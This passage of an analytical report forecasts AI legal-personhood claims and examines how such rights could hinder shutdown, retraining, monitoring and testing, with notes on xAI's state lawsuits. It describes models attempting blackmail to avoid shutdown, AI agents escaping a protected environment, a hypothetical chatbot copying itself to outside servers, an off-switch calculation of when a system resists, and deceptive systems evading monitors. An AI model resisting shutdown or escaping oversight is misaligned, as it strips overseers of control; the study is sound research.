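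### How long did earlier claims take?

| Claims | First proposal to first filing | First filing to a top-court ruling | First filing to first win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations, United States | No scholarly proposal came first | A few years at most (ruling in 1809) | The same case |
| Nature, Ecuador | 38 years (1972 to 2010) | At most 11 years (2010 to 2021) | 8 months (July 2010 to March 2011) |
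| Nature, Colombia | 43 years (1972 to 2015) | Under 2 years (2015 to 2016) | The same case |
| Nature, United States | 45 years (1972 to 2017) | None | None |
| Animals, American habeas petitions | 38 years (1975 to 2013) | 8½ years (2013 to 2022) | None after 13 years |
| AI systems | 34 years (1992 to 2026) | None | None |

The dates for nature start with Stone's article and those for AI with Solum's. The dates for animals start in 1975, when Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation*, which Famous Trials' *The Animal Rights (Personhood) Trials* treats as the founding statement of the movement. Other starting points are possible. Singer's book was moral philosophy, not a legal proposal, and starting the AI interval with Stone's mention of computers in 1972 would lengthen it to 54 years.

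The two 38-year gaps match by coincidence, so adding 38 years to 1992 to get 2030 would be a poor way to predict a lawyers' petition. Ecuador needed a new constitution, while the American animal petitions needed an organisation willing to bring them. Steven Wise founded the Nonhuman Rights Project in 2007, and it filed its first petitions six years later. If a similar group for AI systems started today and took as long, it would file in late 2032.

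The time from filing to ruling is a better guide, because courts follow similar procedures whoever the petitioner is. In Michigan, a trial judge rejected the petition for seven chimpanzees after five days, according to Nonhuman Rights Project's *The DeYoung Prisoners*, but the appeal took until October 2025, 22 months after filing. Connecticut's appeals court ruled after 21 months and Hawaii's after 27. Tommy's first appeal took a year. The Pittsburgh case took slightly less than a year from its filing in October 2025, which Davis (2025) announced in *We’ve filed a second lawsuit against the Pittsburgh Zoo*. Since a trial judge can also give a reasoned ruling, 18 months from filing is a sensible assumption for an AI case.

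### Which past cases should count?

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely a new event is or how soon it will happen. The best one depends on the event. Corporations are a good reference class for indirect claims, because they already had legal status and went to court over money. Rivers are better for recognition by a legislature. The American animal petitions are the closest match for a direct claim that lawyers bring to an unwilling court.

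A broader class can give a very different answer. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Key NhRP Achievements and Legal Firsts* (2025) includes a May 2020 ruling in which Pakistan's Islamabad High Court affirmed that animals have rights and ordered a zoo to send an elephant named Kaavan to a sanctuary. Adding the cases of Kaavan, Cecilia the chimpanzee and Estrellita the monkey to the nine American losses that Penington counted by January 2025 changes the record from no wins in nine cases to three in twelve.

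That record is misleading because the three foreign cases are famous for having succeeded. A petition that a court in Lahore or Córdoba rejected in a paragraph would probably not appear on any list, so the record includes nearly all the wins but may miss many of the losses. Using a database that also records failures would partly correct this, though even a careful one will miss cases that nobody reported. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *New York (USA) Court Case*, for example, lists the claims for Tommy and Kiko as having failed in 2018.

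The same bias affects the intervals. Famous Trials lists a 1991 lawsuit in the name of Kama, a dolphin, although accounts of animal personhood often begin with the 2013 petitions. The suit tried to stop Kama's transfer from an aquarium to the US Navy, and a federal judge dismissed it because Kama had no standing. Starting with Kama shortens the wait for a first filing from 38 years to 16 and lengthens the wait for an American win from 13 years to 35. Lawyers also sued in the name of the Byram River, which runs between New York and Connecticut, within three years of Stone's article. The table shows a 45-year gap only because it uses the better-known Colorado River suit.

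The precedents don't include proposals that never led to a lawsuit. Adding them would make the typical wait longer, and for some ideas the wait would never end.

### From a yearly chance to a date

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the rate stays the same, the chance that the event happens at least once within *n* years is:

**P = 1 − (1 − h)^n**

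Here *h* is the yearly chance of the event, so (1 − *h*) is the chance that a year passes without it. Raising (1 − *h*) to the power *n* gives the chance that *n* years pass without it, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that the event happens within *n* years.

| Assumed yearly chance of a lawyers' petition | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
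| 15% | 56% | 80% |

No record of past AI petitions exists to show which rate is right. One check uses only the time that has passed without a petition. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event from its past frequency, gives different answers depending on whether a forecaster counts in years or days. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects this. Under the corrected rule, if an event has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is m/(m + n).

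The chance of a petition in the next five years depends on when we start counting the years without one. Solum's article appeared 34 years ago, so counting from then gives 5/39, or 13%. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, four years ago, gives 5/9, or 56%. The later date makes more sense, because before 2022 hardly anyone had used a chatbot that they might want to protect. A 56% chance over five years is equivalent to about 15% a year.

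The two methods diverge over longer periods. Over ten years, the corrected rule gives 71%, compared with 80% for a constant annual rate of 15%, because it lowers the estimated rate after each year without a petition. The Nonhuman Rights Project's slow start is another reason to consider rates below 15%. A plausible range is 5% to 20% a year.

### The odds of winning

Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, can turn a short record of wins and losses into a probability:

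**(wins + 1) / (attempts + 2)**

The rule in effect adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record, so a forecaster doesn't treat a few failures as proof that success is impossible. With no wins in nine animal lawsuits, it gives the next lawsuit a 1/11, or 9%, chance of winning. The broader record of three wins in twelve gives 4/14, or 29%, but that figure is too high because the record is missing foreign losses.

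Laplace's rule treats each attempt as separate evidence, like repeated tosses of the same coin, but the animal lawsuits were closely linked. One organisation brought them, mostly with the same argument, and the judges read one another's decisions. Duane Morris' *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another “Personhood” Case* notes that the Project had already lost on the same issue in New York, Connecticut and California before its appeal failed in Michigan. Justice Jaffe's ruling on Hercules and Leo followed a decision that bound her, so it added almost no new evidence about what an undecided court would do.

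One way to allow for this is to count states instead of lawsuits. Excluding Hawaii, where the top court has yet to rule, the Project has lost in six states, which gives 1/8, or about 13%. Treating the whole campaign as a single failed attempt gives 1/3, or 33%. Neither count is clearly correct. The chance would be much lower than 9% for a lawyer who repeated the chimpanzee argument in New York, where the state's highest court has already rejected it, but might be higher for one with a new argument in a state that has never considered the issue.

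Another problem with Laplace's rule is that it gives the first attempt a 50% chance. Few lawyers in 2013 would have given Tommy an even chance of being declared a person. Davidson makes the same objection in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which forecasts human-level AI, and prefers to choose a starting probability by comparing similar cases. If the first petition had a one in *X* chance, one version of Davidson's method gives the next petition a 1/(*X* + 9) chance after nine losses. That is about 5% for a starting chance of one in ten, and slightly under 1% for one in a hundred.

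So a reasonable forecaster could use anything from 1% to 33%. The 9% figure is a convenient middle value, and its apparent precision comes from the formula rather than the evidence.

### Multiplying the stages

To win a contested American case, lawyers would have to file a petition, persuade the court that someone can sue for the AI system, and obtain a ruling in its favour. New York let anyone petition for a detained chimpanzee, so the animal cases provide little evidence about the second step. AI petitioners would have to establish standing, satisfy the rules on next friends and settle which copy of the system is the party. An even chance of overcoming these obstacles is a generous assumption, given what happened to Seth Brunell in Vermont.

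The chance of recognition by this route within ten years is therefore 80% × 50% × 9%, or about 3.6%. Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the estimate.

| Input | Central value | Basis | Low and high values | Resulting chance of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers file within ten years | 80% | Assumed 15% a year | 40% to 97% (5% or 30% a year) | 1.8% to 4.4% |
| The court accepts that someone can sue for the system | 50% | Assumed | 25% to 75% | 1.8% to 5.4% |
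| The judge rules for the system | 9% | Laplace's rule, nine animal lawsuits | 1% to 33% | 0.4% to 13% |

The chance of winning affects the result most by far. Even if lawyers were certain to file, the result would rise only from 3.6% to 4.5%. Davidson similarly found that the starting probability affected forecasts of human-level AI more than any other input. The result ranges from 0.1% with all three low values to 24% with all three high values.

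The calculation applies the 9% to a whole campaign because petitions that make the same argument would probably fail for the same reason. If five petitions each had an independent 9% chance, at least one would win 38% of the time. The calculation does not account for delay. A petition filed in 2036 would not produce a ruling that year, and allowing 18 months for a decision reduces the estimate to about 3.4%.

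Recognition could also come from a legislature, as it did for the Whanganui River, from a foreign court, or from a case the developer supports. No formula gives a rate for these routes, but assuming a 1% chance each year gives almost 10% over ten years, or about 13% when combined with the 3.6%.

More than two-thirds of that total comes from an assumption about events outside contested American litigation. The total is still lower than the 22% chance that Manifold's traders gave to legal personhood in any country by the end of 2030, which is only four years away.

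The 13% also excludes laws passed by city councils. In September 2023 the Nonhuman Rights Project helped pass an ordinance in Ojai, California, that gives elephants a right to liberty. A sympathetic council could pass a similar ordinance for AI systems after a single evening of debate. The probability would be much higher if the forecasting question counted local laws, even though a state could cancel such an ordinance as easily as Ohio cancelled Lake Erie's rights.

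### What is different about AI?

More filings by people without lawyers are very likely, because AI systems can plead for themselves and draft court papers. If the yearly chance of another filing like Brunell's is between 40% and 60%, the chance of at least one within five years is between 92% and 99%. AI help matters less to lawyers, who still face the cost of appeals and possible penalties.

AI systems are also changing much faster than chimpanzees or rivers, so a constant yearly chance is probably wrong. Suppose the chance that lawyers file a petition is 10% in 2027 and rises by five percentage points a year as AI systems become more humanlike and more people depend on them. The chance of a petition within five years is then 68%, compared with 56% if the yearly chance stays at 15%.

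Lawyers can respond quickly when they have a client and a reason to sue. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The nonprofit groups filed this catastrophic-risk suit against OpenAI and its rivals about four months after the incident. They were protecting human beings, and the law already recognised the kind of claim they made. A petition on behalf of an AI system would take longer to prepare, but strong evidence that a model could suffer might still lead to one within a year.

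Rapid change in AI makes a filed case less likely to reach a ruling. Beulah, one of the Connecticut elephants, died a month after the appeals court ruled on her case. A developer might replace a model well before the first appeal, then promise to keep its files and ask the judge to dismiss the case because nothing remained to decide.

Companies' money mainly increases the number of indirect claims. Developers already have speech defences before several courts. If we assume a 25% chance each year of an appellate ruling on one of them, the chance of a ruling within five years is 76%. In a direct claim, developers would usually spend their money opposing it, unless they wanted the petitioner to win.

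Exclusion laws hardly change the 3.6% estimate, although a ban in California would matter more. If one petition in ten ended up in a state with such a law and automatically failed, the estimate would fall to just over 3%.

### Ranges for each event

These ranges combine the calculations with the adjustments for AI. They run from December 2026 and cover recognition by national and state bodies, but not by city councils.

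| Event | By the end of 2031 | By the end of 2036 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another direct claim without lawyers | 92–99% | Over 99% | 40–60% a year |
| A lawyers' petition | 25–65% | 40–90% | 5–20% a year |
| A reasoned ruling on personhood | 10–40% | 20–65% | 18 months' delay, and a 50–75% chance that the judge reaches the question |
| A top-court ruling, in any country | 2–10% | 5–25% | Top courts take the case about as often as they did for animals, with further delay |
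| Recognition, in any country and by any route | 3–15% | 5–25% | A 9% chance of winning a contested case, plus 0.3–2% a year for other routes |

The top-court figures also rely on a small sample. The Nonhuman Rights Project has filed in seven states, and the highest courts of three of them, New York, Colorado and Hawaii, agreed to hear an animal petition. The recognition range would be wider if it included the full uncertainty about winning, which alone could move the result for American courts from below 1% to 13%.

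The Hawaii Supreme Court's decision about the elephants Mari and Vaigai should change these estimates soonest. Laplace's rule, applied state by state, currently gives the next animal campaign a 13% chance of success. A win for the elephants would raise this to 22%, while a loss would lower it only to 11%, because courts in six other states have already rejected such claims. A win should raise the chance for an AI system by less, since the justices would be relying on evidence about elephants.

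If lawyers filed a petition on behalf of an AI system, it would get far more attention than it deserved as a sign of legal recognition. The estimate already treats this first stage as likely, so the filing would raise the ten-year chance of a contested American win only from 3.6% to 4.5%. If a judge then accepted a next friend for the system, the chance would double to 9%, even though the order might look like a technicality.

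Some early orders should hardly change a forecast. In January 2026 a Pennsylvania judge issued a habeas order for the Pittsburgh elephants, which the Nonhuman Rights Project celebrated as the state's first for a nonhuman animal (*History made*, 2026). The court had already scheduled a hearing on the zoo's request to dismiss the case, and dismissed it in February.

Years without a petition should also lower the estimate. If lawyers have filed nothing by the end of 2027, the corrected version of Laplace's rule lowers the chance of a petition in the following five years from 56% to 50%. If they still have filed nothing by the end of 2029, the five-year chance falls to 42%. The estimate should fall faster if developers retire several popular models in that time and nobody with a lawyer objects.

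A developer's public support for a petition would justify the largest increase in the chance of recognition. The 9% figure comes from cases that the owners contested, so it would no longer be a sensible starting point if the company that controlled the system wanted the petition to succeed.

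## How could rights claims constrain AI safety measures?

A court is unlikely to recognise an AI system as a person in the next ten years, but a rights claim can delay a safety measure without that recognition. In April 2026, 18 days after Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, a federal court stopped the state from enforcing its main AI law. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that the court issued the order before ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and that xAI relied on its own rights. Rights belonging to an AI system could also restrict what a developer does with its own model.

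### Which right would bear on which measure?

A developer or regulator can control a dangerous AI system in at least six ways. The rights in the middle column are hypothetical, but companies and users can already make the claims in the right-hand column, with varying chances of success.

| Safety measure | Right that an AI system might claim | Claim that a company or user could make now |
|---|---|---|
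| Shutdown, with the files kept | Liberty | The developer's property rights; users' right to receive speech |
| Deletion | Continued existence | The developer's property rights |
| Retraining | Integrity of its identity; freedom of thought | The developer's freedom of speech |
| Monitoring | Privacy; silence | Users' privacy; the developer's trade secrets |
| Adversarial testing | Freedom from cruel treatment and from experiments without consent | The developer's trade secrets, if outsiders do the testing |
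| Limits on deployment | Liberty; freedom of expression | The developer's and users' freedom of speech |

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, examine shutdown and deletion most closely. They assume for the sake of argument that some future AI system is a natural person, and suggest that its most basic right would be "continuity of existence". This would let it keep a persistent state and a single identity, and would protect it from permanent deletion. An off-switch that saves the system's weights and current state preserves all of these. It takes away only liberty, which the law already restricts for prisoners and people in quarantine. Unlike a prisoner, who also loses years of life, a suspended system does not age or experience anything.

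Much of this conclusion follows from how Alexander and Simon define the right. They mention, without endorsing it, a broader version in which the right includes access to the energy a system needs to run. If a court or treaty adopted that version, a long shutdown could violate the right even if the developer saved every file.

Retraining is harder to classify because it changes the system itself. Alexander and Simon compare it to court-ordered psychiatric treatment and want judges to examine it very closely, noting that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls it "brainwashing". A right against retraining would interfere with ordinary development far more than a right against deletion, because developers retrain models all the time but can store old ones fairly cheaply. A developer could save the original and retrain a copy, but this would satisfy the right only if the law treated the saved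 files, rather than the copy in use, as the person.

A right to privacy might require inspectors to get a warrant before monitoring an AI system, whether by reading its messages or by examining the activity inside its network. Alexander and Simon's plan would require AI persons to report any dangerous goals they noticed in themselves, and they ask how to punish those that failed to do so. This would give AI persons less protection than human suspects, who may stay silent. Giving AI systems a legal status like a company's would avoid this conflict with the right to silence, because companies have no right against self-incrimination.

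Adversarial testing may be the most vulnerable of the six measures, although it gets much less attention than the off-switch. Testers try to make a model misbehave, often by deceiving it about its situation. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Explaining the deception to get the model's consent would ruin the test. Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits cruel treatment, as well as scientific experiments on people without their free consent. Governments may not suspend that article even in an emergency, so balancing the system's rights against public safety would be harder for testing than for a shutdown. A court might still decide that a safety test is more like a police sting than an experiment.

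An AI system's rights would add little to disputes about deployment, such as those over who may use a model and for what, because developers and users already have their own claims.

These conflicts would mostly disappear if AI systems had only the kind of legal status that companies have. Alexander and Simon see no off-switch problem for juridical persons such as companies, because the state can dissolve them. But dissolving a company would not stop the software that ran it, so a regulator would need a separate power to switch off the AI agent. The proposal by Leibo and colleagues to grant rights one at a time could also leave out any right to resist retraining.

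### What does filing a case do by itself?

A rights claim starts to constrain a safety measure when a judge issues an interim order, the defendant has to preserve evidence, or the cost of the case changes the defendant's behaviour. Filing a complaint does not by itself oblige anyone to stop the measure, and Seth Brunell's case in Vermont probably cost OpenAI very little.

A temporary restraining order from a federal judge normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. A two-week delay would hardly matter to a developer retiring an old model, but it could matter a great deal if a system was spreading across other companies' servers. The applicant usually has to provide security to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. For a popular commercial model, this could be far more than a campaign group could raise, although judges sometimes set a low amount in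 public-interest cases.

The duty to preserve evidence is easier to trigger because it applies once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit. In a dispute over whether deleting a model would wrong it, the model itself is the most important evidence. A petitioner might therefore keep a model from being deleted for months without persuading a judge of any claim about AI rights. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI imposed a similar requirement, ordering the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

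A developer can switch a model off and still preserve its files. Preservation becomes a safety problem when the files themselves are dangerous, for example because a thief could run them or the system might restart itself. A judge could address this risk by allowing the developer to keep one encrypted copy on a machine with no network connection.

If a case survived the early motions, lawyers could demand internal test results and question safety staff under oath. A developer that expected this might stop publishing candid assessments of its models' apparent distress, since a petitioner could quote them. It might also delay retiring a model or keep a troublesome one running for a few users. Outsiders would have difficulty observing these effects, because companies rarely announce that they changed a safety decision on legal advice. Most direct claims would fail at the start for lack of standing,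 so the effects would probably be small until one case got further.

### A regulator orders a shutdown

Suppose a state safety agency finds that Heron, a chatbot with two million users, has been copying its own files to outside servers. On Monday the agency orders the developer, Calder AI, to shut Heron down by Thursday and keep its files. The agency says it will decide within 60 days whether Calder must delete them. On Tuesday a group called Friends of Heron asks a federal court to block both the shutdown and any deletion.

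The group could sue on behalf of its members or on behalf of Heron. The agency's order would cut off members who use the chatbot, and a court could restore their access, so some of them probably have standing. They would have to rely on a right of their own, such as the right to receive speech, so theirs would be an indirect claim.

The group could sue directly on Heron's behalf only as its next friend, and a judge could reject that claim within a day for lack of standing. The judge might also call any claim about deletion premature, because the agency has not yet ordered Heron's deletion.

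If anyone has standing, the group can ask for a preliminary injunction, which would last until trial. The US Supreme Court set out the usual test in 2008, when it sided with the Navy in a dispute over sonar and marine mammals. The test has four parts, much like the Vermont rules that applied to Brunell's motions, and the applicant must satisfy all of them.

| Question for the judge | Suspension | Deletion |
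|---|---|---|
| Is the group likely to win? | Probably not. Heron has no recognised rights, and it is unsettled whether chatbot output is speech | Probably not, for the same reasons |
| Would the harm be irreparable? | Not for Heron, which could resume where it stopped. Users might suffer some lasting distress | Yes, unless another copy survives |
| Who would suffer more? | The public, if the agency is right about the copying | Possibly Heron or its users, since a system that is already off poses little danger |
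| What is in the public interest? | Stopping the copying quickly | Keeping the files until a hearing, if Calder can store them safely |

The judge would almost certainly let the suspension go ahead, and could do so without addressing whether Heron is a person. In a 2026 case about a Minnesota AI law, a judge denied xAI an injunction without discussing whether the company was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

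Deletion is a closer question, but an applicant with almost no chance of winning should not get an injunction, however serious the harm. A judge uneasy about destroying Heron would more likely order Calder to keep the files as evidence, or wait for Calder to bring its own claim.

Calder would have a much better case than the group. Calder is a legal person, Heron is its valuable property, and the Constitution does not let a state take property without due process of law. A court would have to decide how much process Calder should get, and when.

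Courts answer that question with the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits before he had a hearing, and the Supreme Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough. It weighed three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

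Alexander and Simon argue that the same test would work for an AI system that the law treated as a natural person. Calder's private interest is mainly money, while Heron's would be liberty if the agency suspended it and existence if the agency deleted it.

The timing of the hearing matters a great deal. As a rough illustration, suppose one shutdown order in five is a mistake, and a hearing takes 30 days and corrects every mistake. If the agency acts first, systems wrongly lose an average of six days of running time per order (20% of 30), whereas if the hearing comes first, every dangerous system runs for another 30 days. Courts do not calculate like this, but the comparison explains why health officials can often quarantine someone before a full hearing.

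Deleting Heron before a hearing would be much harder to justify. One order in five would destroy a system the agency should have left alone, and no later hearing could undo the mistake. Waiting would cost the public little more than storage, because Heron would already be off. Alexander and Simon would treat deleting an AI person as equivalent to the death penalty, so it would require a trial and a higher standard of proof, and might be unlawful where capital punishment is banned.

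The *Mathews* test applies only to governments. If Calder decided on its own to switch Heron off, neither the group nor Heron could demand a hearing under the Constitution. They would need a statute, a contract or some other private right against the company.

### Would AI rights make the off-switch illegal?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called demands for AI rights a huge mistake. He warned in the *Guardian* in December 2025 that AI was showing signs of self-preservation and that humans should be ready to shut it down. Alexander and Simon list Bengio with the historian Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and the physicist Max Tegmark as people who fear that AI rights would outlaw the switch humans need to stop a dangerous system.

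Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any right for AI would lead towards human disempowerment, even one with no obvious connection to a shutdown. In his summary of their paper, Hoel writes that rights exist to give their holders "freedom from control, along with substantial powers to act in the world". An AI system with rights would to that extent be beyond human control. The pair expect a small first right to lead to larger ones because people see AI systems as human much more readily than they do companies, and because an AI system can argue for its own rights. Some systems would use whatever rights they had to press for full natural personhood, even if they were not conscious and did not deserve it.

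Hoel thinks running companies would give AI systems a shortcut to legal rights, because they would inherit all the rights that companies have won, including the right to spend money on elections. He and Aguirre want humans to control AI systems, and they want every system to be registered and its decisions to be readable in court. They also recommend "qualiaphobic" AI, meaning networks designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If developers built only such systems, denying them rights would be unlikely to wrong anyone.

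The history of corporations only partly supports this argument, because companies won many rights but never all those of a human being. The claim about inherited rights also overstates Delaware's draft bill, which gives the rights to the company, not to the agent that runs it. However, an agent that spends a company's money with little supervision would still have influence. The proposal for qualiaphobic AI depends on knowing which designs could be conscious, and there is no agreed way to tell. Lawmakers who required qualiaphobic designs might also face a lawsuit like xAI's.

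In their legal response to Bengio, Alexander and Simon ask what the law should do if somebody builds a person-like AI system. They do not advocate rights for current systems or argue that anyone should build more person-like ones, and they say a ban on developing such systems may well be the best plan. On their account, a candidate for natural personhood would have to reason, act autonomously, keep a persistent identity, be morally aligned, be able to keep promises and perhaps be sentient. A system that nobody could align would probably not qualify, so its supposed rights could not prevent people from shutting it down.

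Humans would keep their own right to protection from AI, which governments would have a duty to enforce. When rights conflict, courts look for the least restrictive measure that will do the job. Alexander and Simon argue that in almost every dangerous situation this would be suspension, and they propose a procedure for it:

1. A trusted monitoring AI, which is not itself a person, detects signs of danger and suspends the system at once. Their example is Bengio's own proposed Scientist AI, which would be highly intelligent but have few goals and little power to act.
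2. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the case. An agent whom the system chose in advance speaks for it while it is off.
3. The board restores the system or keeps it suspended, and the decision is open to appeal.
4. At regular reviews the government has to justify continuing the suspension, perhaps by showing that no new alignment method would make the system safe.

The regular reviews are necessary because a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion, but they could become expensive. If the agency suspended 10,000 copies of one model and the law treated each as a separate person, the reviews might require 10,000 agents and a hearing for every copy. A board would also sometimes restore a dangerous system by mistake, and Alexander and Simon accept that some risk would remain. They expect the most controversy over suspending a system for what it might do, though they point to precedents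 such as no-fly lists and laws that keep some sex offenders in custody after their sentences.

The hardest case for this plan is a system that seemed well aligned when the state recognised it but later proved deceptive. The state could suspend the system but not withdraw its natural personhood, and the monitor might not detect the danger in time. A narrower version of Bengio's worry therefore remains. Even if the law permits an off-switch, rights would give opponents of a particular shutdown more grounds to ask a judge to delay it.

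Alexander and Simon also think that rights could make a shutdown easier, because a capable system might resist deletion but accept suspension. They draw on the "off-switch game", Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of when a machine will let a human turn it off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system values its survival at 100 points, resisting takes 10 points of effort, and resistance works one time in five. If shutdown means deletion, the system loses 100 points by accepting and an average of 90 by resisting (10 plus 80% of 100), so it resists. If shutdown means suspension, and the system loses only 5 points by accepting, it would lose an average of 14 by resisting (10 plus 80% of 5), so it accepts.

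The result changes if the system does not believe the promise, or cares more about a short-term goal than about its own survival. Researchers could test part of the theory now, without giving any model a right, by telling models that their files will survive a shutdown and checking whether the models resist less.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein base their case for AI rights on trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they describe humans and a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by attacking, although both would be better off at peace, and neither can make a promise the other can trust. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) likens the economic rights they propose to those of legal persons such as companies, which can make contracts, own property, sue and be sued. Courts would enforce agreements between the two sides,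 and many small deals over time would make peace worth more to both than a fight. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many animals have, would do little for human safety.

Alexander and Simon, by contrast, suspect that economic rights would not secure an AI system's cooperation when its existence is at stake, and that only rights the state cannot withdraw may do so. The two pairs recommend nearly opposite rights for the same purpose. Economic rights fit more easily with the six safety measures because no economic right directly forbids a shutdown. But they would let an AI system accumulate money, which it could spend on computing power and lawyers.

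Arbel, Goldstein and Salib list two further objections in their article on A-corps. One is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The other is that AI systems might gradually take over the economy without breaking any law. Trade gives an AI a reason to cooperate only while it needs something from humans, so the argument that trade encourages cooperation works best for AI systems that are roughly our equals. The threat of legal penalties also depends on identifying the right AI, because if a court seizes the assets of the wrong one, the AI that caused the harm has no reason to change.

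Other researchers ask whether safety measures could wrong an AI system even if it had no legal rights. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims concluded in 2025 that AI safety and AI welfare are in moderately strong tension, because constraining, deceiving and altering a being that could suffer would need justification. They look for measures that serve both aims. One example is Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company, which makes retirement reversible without obliging the company to keep any model running. Another proposal is to build systems whose main goal is to be off. Schwitzgebel objects that designing persons to value their lives lightly "arguably makes things worse, not better".

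*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, 2024) rejects the whole debate, calling robot rights a "smoke screen". It argues that machines cannot have rights, that the closest comparison is with corporate rights, and that talk of machine rights could shield today's AI from legal accountability. The first argument would not persuade anyone who thinks a future system might be conscious. The comparison with corporations is more convincing, because the rights that have delayed an AI law belong to a company.

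### xAI's lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota

Schneier describes AI companies' use of the First Amendment against bereaved families in *Garcia* and *Raine* as part of a larger pattern. Suing a state can have a wider effect than these cases, because a win may stop a law from applying at all.

Colorado's original AI Act dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that could lead to decisions disfavouring people. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that key terms were too vague, that the law regulated work done in other states, and that complying would force xAI to change how it trained its chatbot, Grok, violating the company's freedom of speech. The US Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, arguing that the law threatened America's lead in AI. Three days later a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court ruled on xAI's request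 for an injunction.

The argument about Grok's training matters most for safety, and the April order left it undecided. If a court accepted that training a model is a form of speech, a state that ordered a developer to retrain a model for safety would have to defend the order under the First Amendment. A court would probably uphold an order to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, because the state would have a very strong reason for it, but it might not uphold a broad duty to remove bias. In either case, the developer would have grounds to ask for a delay without anyone claiming that Grok had rights.

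Colorado repealed the law on 14 May and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The lawsuit was not the only reason for the repeal, since a group the governor had convened published a revised framework before xAI sued. Federal officials kept up the pressure after the repeal, and their July proposal still singled out the old law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

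In Minnesota, by contrast, xAI failed to get an emergency order against a state law banning "nudification" technology, which turns an image of someone into a realistic picture of them naked. The law, which ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the country, carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for the order two days later, shortly before the law took effect on 1 August. The judge refused on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.

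On 4 September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the same delay. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found no irreparable harm and said "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favoured the state. The Justice Department had backed xAI here too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), but this was not enough to win an interim order.

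The refusal does not mean that the law is valid. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), although unsympathetic to Musk and to nudification apps, says there were real problems with how broadly the legislature wrote it. A company with the same argument and better timing might have done better. It would still have had to show that its interests outweighed the harm to people whose images the technology could expose, and a state defending a safety law would usually rather point to identifiable victims like these than to a general risk of catastrophe.

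Two cases are too few to show how often such challenges succeed, but they can be compared with direct claims. xAI obtained a pause in Colorado within three weeks, while Brunell's motions failed within a day. An AI company has standing whenever a law threatens it with fines, and it can pay for an appeal. For the next few years, companies' lawsuits should be a better guide to when a court will next block an AI safety rule than petitions on behalf of chatbots.

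Company rights can also protect safety measures. If Anthropic's First Amendment claim against the Pentagon persuades judges that a developer's choices about its model are protected expression, companies could use the same principle to keep their safeguards or to resist laws that require them.

Both of xAI's cases remain open. Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended and the litigation was continuing. Minnesota has asked the court to dismiss the case there, arguing that xAI lacks standing and that the law is constitutional, but the judge put that request on hold. xAI appealed on the day it lost. The appeals court could uphold the refusal solely because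 xAI delayed, which would leave the free-speech question for the trial judge.
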